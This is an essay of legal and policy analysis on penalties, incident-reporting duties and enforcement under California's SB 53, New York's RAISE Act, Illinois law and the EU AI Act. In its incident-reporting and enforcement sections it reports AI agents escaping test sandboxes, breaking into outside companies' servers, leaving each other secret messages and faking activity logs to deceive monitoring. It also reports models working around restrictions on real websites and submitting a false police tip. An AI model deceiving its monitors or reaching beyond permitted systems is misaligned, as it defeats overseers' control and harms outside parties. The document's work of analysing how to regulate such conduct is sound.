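The next year's bill, SB 53, at first set a maximum penalty of $10 million and a scale with higher penalties for more serious violations. Amendments in September 2025 cut the maximum to $1 million and replaced the scale with the word "severity". According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns, and the result is "much more lenient" than SB 1047. The penalty amounts are more lenient, but SB 53 lets the state penalise a company before anyone is hurt or in imminent danger,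 which SB 1047's percentage penalties did not.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still called $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and said it could punish companies acting in good faith for technical mistakes. They asked that companies have at least 60 days to correct a violation without penalty and that enforcement focus on material failures, but the enacted clause includes neither provision.

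New York made the same cut a few months later. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the basis of agreed changes that reduced these to $1 million and $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how language from California's law replaced much of the text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* presents the lower penalties as part of this alignment, which could make it easier for developers to comply in several states.

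Consistency between the two states' laws is a good reason for them to impose the same duties, because a company can then write one framework instead of two, but it is a poor reason for them to set the same penalties. A company that complies with the law pays no penalty in either state, whatever the maximum is.

Illinois adopted New York's reduced amounts. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and the Daily Herald reports that the House passed it unanimously and five senators voted against it. At the signing, Attorney General Kwame Raoul acknowledged that one could argue $3 million was not enough but called it "a beginning step", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

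### What $1 million means to a large developer

A developer with $50 billion in annualised revenue, about the scale of the largest AI companies in late 2026, takes in roughly $95,000 a minute.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First violation, all three laws | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| Later violation, New York and Illinois | $3 million | 32 minutes |
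| First violation, RAISE Act as first passed | $10 million | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Later violation, RAISE Act as first passed | $30 million | 5 hours 15 minutes |
| First violation, SB 1047, model costing $1 billion to train | $100 million | 17.5 hours |
| Later violation, SB 1047, same model | $300 million | 2.2 days |

A $1 million penalty is the same share of this company's revenue as $1 is of a $50,000 annual income. For a developer with revenue just over $500 million, the share is a hundred times as large, but still only 0.2 per cent. SB 1047's penalties would have grown with the cost of training, while the amounts in the three current laws are fixed.

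Comparing penalties with revenue can mislead, however, because even a very rich company will obey a rule if breaking it costs more than it saves. A $1 million penalty may be enough to make a company publish a transparency report, which costs little to write, but it is much too small to make a company adopt a safeguard that costs $20 million or delays a profitable release by a month.

The cap also looks low next to the harm the laws are meant to prevent. If breaking a framework raises the chance of a $1 billion loss by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected harm is $1 million. By Becker's reasoning, the maximum penalty would be enough only if the state caught every such breach. If it caught one in four, the penalty would have to be $4 million. At the same detection rate, a breach that raised the chance by one percentage point would require a $40 million penalty.

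Catching even one in four breaches of a framework may be optimistic, because they happen inside the company and the attorney general will usually learn of them only if an employee reports them or something goes visibly wrong.

### How courts might count violations

All of these figures are for a single violation, but none of the three penalty clauses defines what counts as one. If a developer promises in its framework to monitor every test of a hacking model, then runs 200 unmonitored tests over 50 days, the maximum penalty depends on whether the court counts one violation in total, one per day or one per test.

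| What counts as one violation | California | New York or Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| The whole episode | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each day | $50 million | $148 million |
| Each test | $200 million | $598 million |

The highest figure is more than four days' revenue for the $50 billion developer, enough for its board to notice. The New York and Illinois column assumes that every violation after the first counts as "subsequent". A developer would argue that a violation is subsequent only if it comes after a court has found an earlier one. On that reading, the daily and per-test totals would equal California's.

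The developer would have another good argument in New York and Illinois. Both legislatures set a penalty "for each day" in the rule on disclosure statements but not for broken frameworks, which suggests that they did not mean to count broken frameworks by the day. The attorney general could reply that the framework promised monitoring for every test, so the developer broke its promise each time. I would not expect either side to be confident of winning, but I think the argument from the disclosure rule is the stronger one against counting by the day.

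Breaches of different duties are easier to count as separate violations. If the same developer also falsely claimed in public to be following its framework and failed to report a critical safety incident, it would have committed three violations. The maximum penalty would be $3 million in California and, once all the duties apply, $7 million in each of New York and Illinois. The total of $17 million is about three hours of the developer's revenue.

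The penalty for each violation still depends on its severity, so a high number of violations does not guarantee a high total. A judge who accepted a count of 200 violations but thought them minor could set each penalty at $5,000, bringing the total back to $1 million.

### Whether the caps are too low

The industry groups' concern about paperwork has some merit, since the laws require many documents and a company acting in good faith could leave something out of one. That justifies small penalties for small errors, which the laws already allow because penalties depend on severity. A court could fine a company $10,000 for a late document whether the cap is $1 million or $100 million. The low cap makes a difference only in serious cases, where the paperwork argument does not apply. The penalty scale that California dropped from SB 53 would have addressed the concern directly.

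A better argument for low caps is that they encourage cooperation. The state depends on developers for most of what it knows about their models, and a company that expects a ruinous fine has reason to write down less and to have its lawyers argue that an incident did not need reporting. However, a low cap also limits the penalty for staying silent. A company's incentive to admit a breach depends on how much larger the penalty is for a breach it hides than for one it admits. The three laws could have set a low maximum for admitted breaches and a high one for hidden breaches, but they set the same cap for concealing a deadly incident as for publishing an incomplete document.

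Defenders of the caps can also argue that the fine is the smallest part of what a developer stands to lose. A company publicly sued for breaking its own safety promises could lose customers and investors, and the lawsuit might help victims who sue for negligence. The New York and Illinois acts expressly preserve other legal remedies, so a developer might owe more than $1 million in total. I find this argument persuasive for a company that sells to banks and hospitals. But the damage to its reputation depends on the attorney general finding the breach and deciding to sue, and an office with limited staff may decide that a $1 million case isn't worth bringing against a company with far more lawyers.

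Managers may also treat a small fine as a fee, as the parents in Haifa seem to have done. The penalties for repeat violations in New York and Illinois reduce that risk a little, but California's maximum does not rise after the first violation.

On balance, the caps are too low for serious breaches. But raising them without changing anything else would give developers more reason to remove from their frameworks any commitment that a court could check. Larger penalties would work better alongside a minimum standard for the commitments in a framework, or a duty of reasonable care like the one in SB 1047, which a developer could not avoid by writing a vague framework.

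## Duties to report safety incidents

California can penalise a developer for hiding an incident only if the law required the developer to report it, and the reporting requirement is narrow. State officials decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the July 2026 attack to them, even though its agents had broken into another company's servers.

### How a report reaches the state

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts any of these events as a critical safety incident:

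- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

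An agent might escape from a developer's test and disable a hospital's computers, and a patient might be injured as a result. The developer's time to report starts when it discovers the incident, which may be long after the event. The developer then decides for itself whether the event meets the definition of a safety incident. If it wrongly decides that the event does not, the state will find out only if someone else reports it.

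The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But the 24-hour rule applies only once there is a critical safety incident. If the developer spots the agent in the hospital's network before anyone gets hurt, the escape probably does not count yet, unless the agent also deceived the developer's monitors. Read literally, the law therefore requires no warning when one would help most, though most companies would presumably call the hospital anyway.

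The report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The statute does not require the cause, the victim's name or the steps taken to prevent a repeat. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to.

The agency must review the report. The agency or the attorney general may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. California's public records law does not apply to these reports, so a journalist or a victim cannot use it to request one. From January 2027 the agency must also send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Only a few companies build frontier models, so the agency may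 have to leave out most of the detail to hide their identities. The reporting rules do not require the agency to investigate or anyone to tell the hospital whose agent attacked it.

### Deadlines in New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois will allow only 72 hours to report an incident when their laws take effect in January 2027. In New York, according to Gluck, the reports go to the Department of Financial Services, and the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. It would be much harder to argue there, as a developer might in California, that an incident has not been "discovered" until the developer's investigation is complete.

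The European Union's AI Act covers more events. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

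The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, replaces "undue delay" with fixed periods that run from when the company learns that its model was involved. It also adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list.

| Law or code | Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
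| California and New York | Critical safety incident with imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

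The European reports are also more detailed. The first report should cover the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

OpenAI, which signed the Code, linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. It is doubtful whether the duty applied, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. However, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI also named GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved. The exemption is a weaker defence if that model was already on sale in Europe.

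### Whether the July attack met California's definition

OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but the loss-of-control category does not apply because nobody has reported an injury. The category for access to model weights does not apply for the same reason. Even with an injury it probably would not apply, since the known losses were credentials, code repositories and five datasets, not the weights of a frontier model. No catastrophic risk materialised either, because the harm was far below the law's thresholds.

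Late amendments in 2025 made the definition this narrow. They added the condition of death or injury, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, and limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York's bill still covered potential harm at that point, according to Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. New York later adopted California's definition.

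The category for deceptive models is the closest fit. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cites a report in which the research non-profit METR found that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. The law's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED describes the law as excluding that kind of evaluation.

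The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that a break-in that exposed five datasets caused far less than $1 billion in damage. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that carry out cyberattacks unsupervised or evade their developer's control, and the July agents did both. OpenAI therefore had at least an arguable duty to report.

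State officials disagreed. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. A court could still read the definition differently, but it would be awkward for the state to seek a penalty for failure to file a report that its own agency had considered unnecessary.

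Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that the law was strong. By September he was more critical, telling Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the attack. He is probably right, because SB 1047 would have required a report of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Such incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request.

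The reporting deadline mattered much less than the definition of a reportable incident. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If that had been reportable, even California's 15-day deadline would have passed by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack began. Under the current definition, a 72-hour deadline would probably have produced no report. An early report might not have prevented the attack, because the Office of Emergency Services had no power to stop the tests.

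### Proposals to change the definition

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, meaning conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information.

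The July attack fits that description, but the warnings of May and June mostly do not, because the agents were then misusing OpenAI's own systems. Monitoring is also a separate duty from reporting, so a developer could monitor its tests, see an escape and still lawfully tell no one, unless the legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks stricter rules could help OpenAI by burdening its competitors. This worry is reasonable for compulsory monitoring and security, which OpenAI itself says cause great cost and delay, but it is a poor argument against a wider duty to report, because a short statement to a state agency takes very little effort to write.

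In September, Governor Newsom ordered a review through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents that had defeated their developers' security protocols. The resulting recommendations include expanding incident reporting, as announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). At the start of December 2026, the definition was still the one the legislature passed in 2025.

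### When reporting is cheaper than silence

Any reporting duty depends on companies reporting their own incidents. The standard analysis is Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's 1994 paper *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, a company that cares only about average cost will report if reporting costs less than pF, where p is the chance that the state finds out and F is now the penalty for not reporting.

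With California's $1 million cap and a 20 per cent chance of discovery, the expected penalty for not reporting, pF, is $200,000. The company will report only if reporting would cost it less than that in legal fees, lost business and other consequences.

Kaplow and Shavell's main result is that the state should set lower penalties for offences that companies report themselves. If the penalty for a reported offence is just under the expected penalty for staying silent, the company reports, and breaking the rule costs it almost as much as before. The state also saves money because it doesn't have to catch companies that report themselves.

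Suppose an incident happened because a developer broke its own frontier AI framework. If the developer hides the incident and the state finds out, the developer could owe $1 million for the breach and another $1 million for failing to report. Assuming a 20% chance that the state finds out, hiding the incident costs $400,000 on average. Reporting costs at least $600,000 more than that if a court imposes the full $1 million for the breach. If the court reduces the penalty to $300,000 because the developer came forward, reporting is cheaper than hiding as long as the other costs of reporting stay below $100,000.

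A California court might well grant such a discount, since the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. But the penalty clause does not mention self-reporting, so a developer deciding whether to report cannot count on one. The legislature could fix this by writing the discount into the law.

The value of p probably varies a great deal between incidents. When a model's escape kills someone, investigators and journalists will look for the cause, and the developer can't expect to hide it for long. Deception during a test may leave no trace outside the company, so the state will usually need an employee to reveal it. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), SB 53's whistleblower protection mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An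 engineer on another team who notices faked logs therefore takes a larger risk by reporting them.

### Keeping reports out of lawsuits

Lawsuits can cost a developer far more than penalties. Suppose a victim has lost $10 million and does not know whose agents attacked it. Suppose also that if the developer says nothing, there is a 20 per cent chance that both the victim and the state find out whose agents they were. The developer's expected costs then depend on whether the victim can see and use the developer's report.

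| | Silence | Report that the victim can use | Report that the victim cannot see or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty for not reporting | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected damages | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 2.2 | 10 | 2 |

If the victim can use the report, the developer saves $7.8 million by staying silent, and only a penalty above $40 million, forty times California's cap, would change that. If the law keeps the report from the victim, reporting costs the developer $200,000 less than staying silent, so the developer will report unless the paperwork costs more than that.

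The victim's loss depends on what the developer would have done without the protection. If the developer would have stayed silent, the victim can expect $2 million with or without the protection, but the protection at least lets the state learn of the danger. If the developer would have reported anyway, the protection costs the victim $8 million on average. So the argument for protecting reports is strongest when companies would otherwise hide most incidents.

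California currently exempts safety incident reports from public records requests, so a victim may never learn whom to sue. But the exemption does not appear to stop a victim who has already sued from asking the court to order the developer to hand over its copy. Developers' lawyers will therefore worry about what the reports contain, even though the reports give victims little help.

A legislature could bar lawyers from using the report itself as evidence but require the developer to tell the victim what happened. That would be fairer to the victim, but the developer would again face most of the $10 million cost and so have a reason to stay silent. A rule that ensures victims find out therefore needs a much larger penalty for hiding incidents. Full protection makes more sense for near misses, which is roughly how aviation regulators use it.

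### What developers disclose voluntarily

If an incident does not meet the definition, a company faces no penalty for not reporting it, so pF is zero. The model then predicts that the company will report only if it benefits from reporting. Several companies have nevertheless disclosed embarrassing incidents that no American law clearly required them to report.

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

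In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. If an officer had taken the tip seriously, detectives could have pursued an innocent person.

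These disclosures are good evidence that fear of penalties isn't the only reason companies report. Anthropic published cases that outsiders might never have traced to it, and took a costly precaution without a regulator's order. The disclosures are also evidence that voluntary reporting can be slow. A 15-day deadline might not have helped much with the police tip, because a deadline that runs from discovery starts only once the company notices the incident. Getting companies to notice incidents sooner would require a legal duty to monitor, as OpenAI has proposed.

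Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what the public learns. Mission Local reports that OpenAI let outside researchers study the July attack but limited them to 18 days of activity, beginning on 26 June, well after the first warnings in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a separate incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar cases remain secret, so the published ones are a poor guide to how often models escape.

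### How much to report, and to whom

The best argument for a narrow reporting threshold is that a broad one could overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports. AI agents often behave oddly during tests, and a rule that covered every attempt to get around a restriction would produce thousands of reports. Developers might also stop looking closely for problems if each one they found created legal work.

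The reporting threshold could be much lower than California's without producing more reports than an agency could handle. A rule could require a report whenever a model enters an outside party's systems without permission, even if no one is hurt. The governor's office counts "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A compulsory rule would uncover more, but an agency could read several hundred short reports a year.

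According to SB 53's findings, the purpose of reporting is to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". *California Reframes AI Regulations* reports that the experts who advised California before it passed the law wanted compulsory reporting to keep minor problems from becoming major ones. A law that mostly requires reports only after a death or an injury cannot do that well. A better rule would also cover escapes that stay inside the developer's network, perhaps with a longer deadline, since those were the warnings OpenAI had in May.

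Confidentiality has a clear benefit in the first days after an incident. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and publishing the details before a fix was ready would have helped criminals exploit it. Developers will also write more candidly to an agency than to the press.

That benefit shrinks once the flaw is fixed, while other developers and possible victims still need the information. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI contacted it the next day. If Hugging Face had only sent a confidential report to a state agency, the two companies might have taken much longer to realize they were investigating the same attack. A sensible rule would keep the first report confidential, require the developer to warn known victims at once, and publish the main facts after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days.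 Under California's system, an incident in February 2027 might first appear in the summary due in January 2028, without the developer's name.

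## Regulators that can inspect, fine and order changes

After the July attack, fifteen American attorneys general could only ask OpenAI to stop its tests. The European Commission, through its AI Office, can inspect developers of general-purpose AI models, fine them and order them to make changes. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the rules of procedure came into force eight days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. For models that were on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

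### From a request for information to a fine

The European Commission normally begins by asking a developer for information. *Article 91*, as published on the Commission's page, lets it demand the developer's safety documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance. Each request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission sent the first requests to more than 30 companies in August 2026.

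If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Outside experts can carry out the evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. A developer that saw the test questions in those logs could train its model to pass.

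CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, objected to the draft rules partly because the Act requires logging as a security measure. The final text allows the Commission to turn logging off only to the extent necessary for the evaluation.

The next step is to make the developer change something. The European Commission's *Article 93* covers three kinds of measure:

- complying with the basic duties that apply to every general-purpose model, such as documentation
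- reducing a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it
- restricting the model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The article uses the word "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that refuses one. Because of the condition on reducing systemic risk, the Commission would have to carry out an evaluation, which takes time, before it could ask OpenAI to contain its tests better. The two sides can also negotiate, and if the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

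The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in an emergency, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings and with only evidence that looks sufficient at first sight. CCIA Europe argued that the Act gives this power over AI systems but not over the models inside them, and asked the Commission to delete the clause, but the Commission kept it. The objection has some merit because an implementing regulation cannot create powers that the Act does not give. The first company to receive such an order will probably make the same argument in court.

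Before fining a developer, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The draft had allowed 14 days, and the industry had asked for four weeks. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, which a California court does not have to find. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the breach to act, and each step in its investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of about ten years.

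### What the largest fine would be

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

For example, a developer with a turnover of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion, which is about eleven days of revenue and 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. If the Commission penalised one breach in four, Becker's formula suggests that this cap would be high enough for breaches with an expected harm of up to $375 million. At the same rate, California's maximum would be high enough only for breaches with an expected harm of up to $250,000.

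Because the cap is based on the previous year's turnover, it is low relative to the current size of a fast-growing company. If turnover has doubled since then, the maximum fine is only 1.5 per cent of current turnover. The fine also depends on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so a first fine is unlikely to come close to the maximum.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

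OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents after their models broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). One question was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

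Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had announced nothing further by 6 December.

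The Hugging Face attack ended in mid-July, before the Commission gained its power to fine in August. Developers' duties had applied for almost a year by then, but OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not punish conduct from before it had that power. The Commission could avoid that argument by relying on conduct that continued into August, such as weak containment, or on misleading answers to its requests.

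The larger dispute is about research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site, explains that the Act also defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market, and "placing on the market" as first making it available in the EU. A company that never releases a model may therefore have no duties concerning it.

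The Commission takes the opposite view. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission as saying that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. The Commission also thinks OpenAI should have reported an escape in May, when the company's models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares that the Act is product legislation, and that applying it to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

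Andrš (2026) takes a middle position in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, arguing that the Act may cover models that a company uses only in-house. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes at its beginning) supports this. It excuses a company's own model only if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot would have trouble meeting that test.

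The Commission's position is strongest for a model that is already on sale, as GPT-5.6 Sol may have been in July. It is weakest for a model the developer never means to release, because even a duty that lasts for a model's whole life applies only if the Act covers that model. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, similarly concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Letting a developer escape the law by running its most dangerous model only in its own laboratory would be strange, but only an amendment could rule that out with certainty.

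Market restrictions also have little effect on an unreleased model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a developer can say it has shut the model down and now uses another. Pandit suggested that regulators specify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem. Cutting off access would have been much more useful in July than a sales ban.

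### What happened to large data protection fines

Since May 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has allowed national regulators to fine companies up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Ireland's regulator handles many of the largest cases because many American and Chinese technology companies have their European headquarters there.

| Company and regulator | Case began | Fine imposed | Amount | Time taken |
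|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, France | May 2018 | January 2019 | €50 million | 8 months |
| WhatsApp, Ireland | December 2018 | September 2021 | €225 million | 2 years 9 months |
| Meta, Ireland | August 2020 | May 2023 | €1.2 billion | 2 years 9 months |
| TikTok, Ireland | September 2021 | May 2025 | €530 million | 3 years 8 months |

All four companies went to court. Google lost in France's highest administrative court in June 2020, about two years after the first complaints. The Irish cases have moved much more slowly. By early 2026 the Irish regulator had imposed more than €4 billion in fines since 2020 and collected about €20 million, or 0.5 per cent. Much of the gap exists because Irish law does not require a company to pay until a court has confirmed the fine, and an appeal delays that confirmation.

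A fine also costs a company less the later it pays. If the company can earn 10 per cent a year on its money, paying a $1.5 billion fine after seven years, without interest, is equivalent to paying about $770 million today. A regulator that ignores this will set its fines too low.

The collection rate for AI Act fines should be higher than the Irish rate, because the Commission imposes the fines itself and, under the EU treaties, an appeal does not automatically suspend payment. Companies that challenge the Commission's competition fines normally pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

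Large regulatory cases can take many years. The European Commission opened its competition case over Google's shopping service in November 2010, imposed a €2.42 billion fine in June 2017 and won the final appeal in September 2024. An AI developer could replace its models many times in that period. Even a three-year investigation would probably end after the model had fallen out of use, though the fine could still affect how the company builds the next one.

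### The ladder of sanctions

If fines take years, a regulator needs other ways to get results. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, is the best-known account of how to combine them. They arranged sanctions in a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company refuses to cooperate, and comes back down if its conduct improves.

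The reasoning is that companies, and the people inside them, have mixed motives. Punishing first will antagonise managers who would have complied anyway, while persuasion alone will fail with managers who comply only when it is profitable. Starting with persuasion and escalating works with both, as long as the company believes the regulator would use its most severe sanction. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic is weak, because companies know it will rarely dare to use it.

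| Step | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Structured dialogue | None |
| Negotiated promise | Commitments that the Commission makes binding | None |
| Demand for changes | Request for measures | None |
| Financial penalty | Up to 3 per cent of turnover | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Suspension | Interim or longer restriction of sales | None |
| Removal | Withdrawal or recall of the model | None |

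California's attorney general can contact a company informally or sue under other laws, but SB 53 itself provides only one sanction, and a mild one. The EU has nearly the full range of sanctions, but the most severe is hard to threaten credibly. Withdrawing a chatbot that millions of Europeans use at work would hurt them as well as the developer, so OpenAI might reasonably doubt that the Commission would do it. Narrower orders, such as an order to disable one capability, are more credible.

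Starting with mild measures such as advice is also unsuitable for some AI risks. It works when a regulator deals with the same company many times over breaches that are individually minor. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator has to begin with a ban, because it can't wait to see whether the developer takes advice. Interim measures would allow that, if they survive a legal challenge.

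Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own safety rules, the regulator approves them or sends them back, and breaking the approved rules is an offence. The state frontier AI laws follow this model but don't require the regulator's approval. If a California agency could reject a framework that promised only "appropriate" monitoring, vague promises would no longer protect a developer.

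### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois has chosen outside auditors instead of a regulator's own inspectors. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, New York removed a similar duty after fierce opposition, and California's legislature added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but later dropped it. Both states now require developers only to disclose whether they use outside evaluators.

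An audit makes a breach more likely to be discovered. If it raises the chance from 10 to 50 per cent, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, the expected penalty rises from at most $100,000 to at most $500,000, which is still much less than a serious safeguard can cost. Skipping the audit is itself a violation with the same maximum, so a developer with something serious to hide might prefer to skip it and pay the penalty.

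The auditor also needs a standard to judge the company against. In Illinois that is mainly the developer's own framework, so a careless company with a vague framework can get a clean report. And if developers choose and pay their auditors, a strict auditor will lose clients. The EU's rules for its own experts offer a partial remedy by requiring the Commission to consider any contracts between an expert and an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. Illinois could go further by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund.

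Audits are still worth having, especially for promises that an outsider can check. An auditor comparing OpenAI's monitoring records with its list of tests in June 2026 could have seen that the company was not monitoring the models' reasoning in the hacking tests. But a yearly audit would have caught this before July only with lucky timing.

### American proposals to block releases

No American regulator has general authority to approve or stop a frontier model. In 2026 the White House briefly considered requiring a review before release, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June made the review voluntary. CSIS reports that five leading developers have agreed to let a federal centre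 test their models.

On 12 June the government did use one compulsory tool, export controls, to block people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Export controls can keep a model away from foreigners, but they are a clumsy way to deal with a model that is dangerous to everyone, including people in the US.

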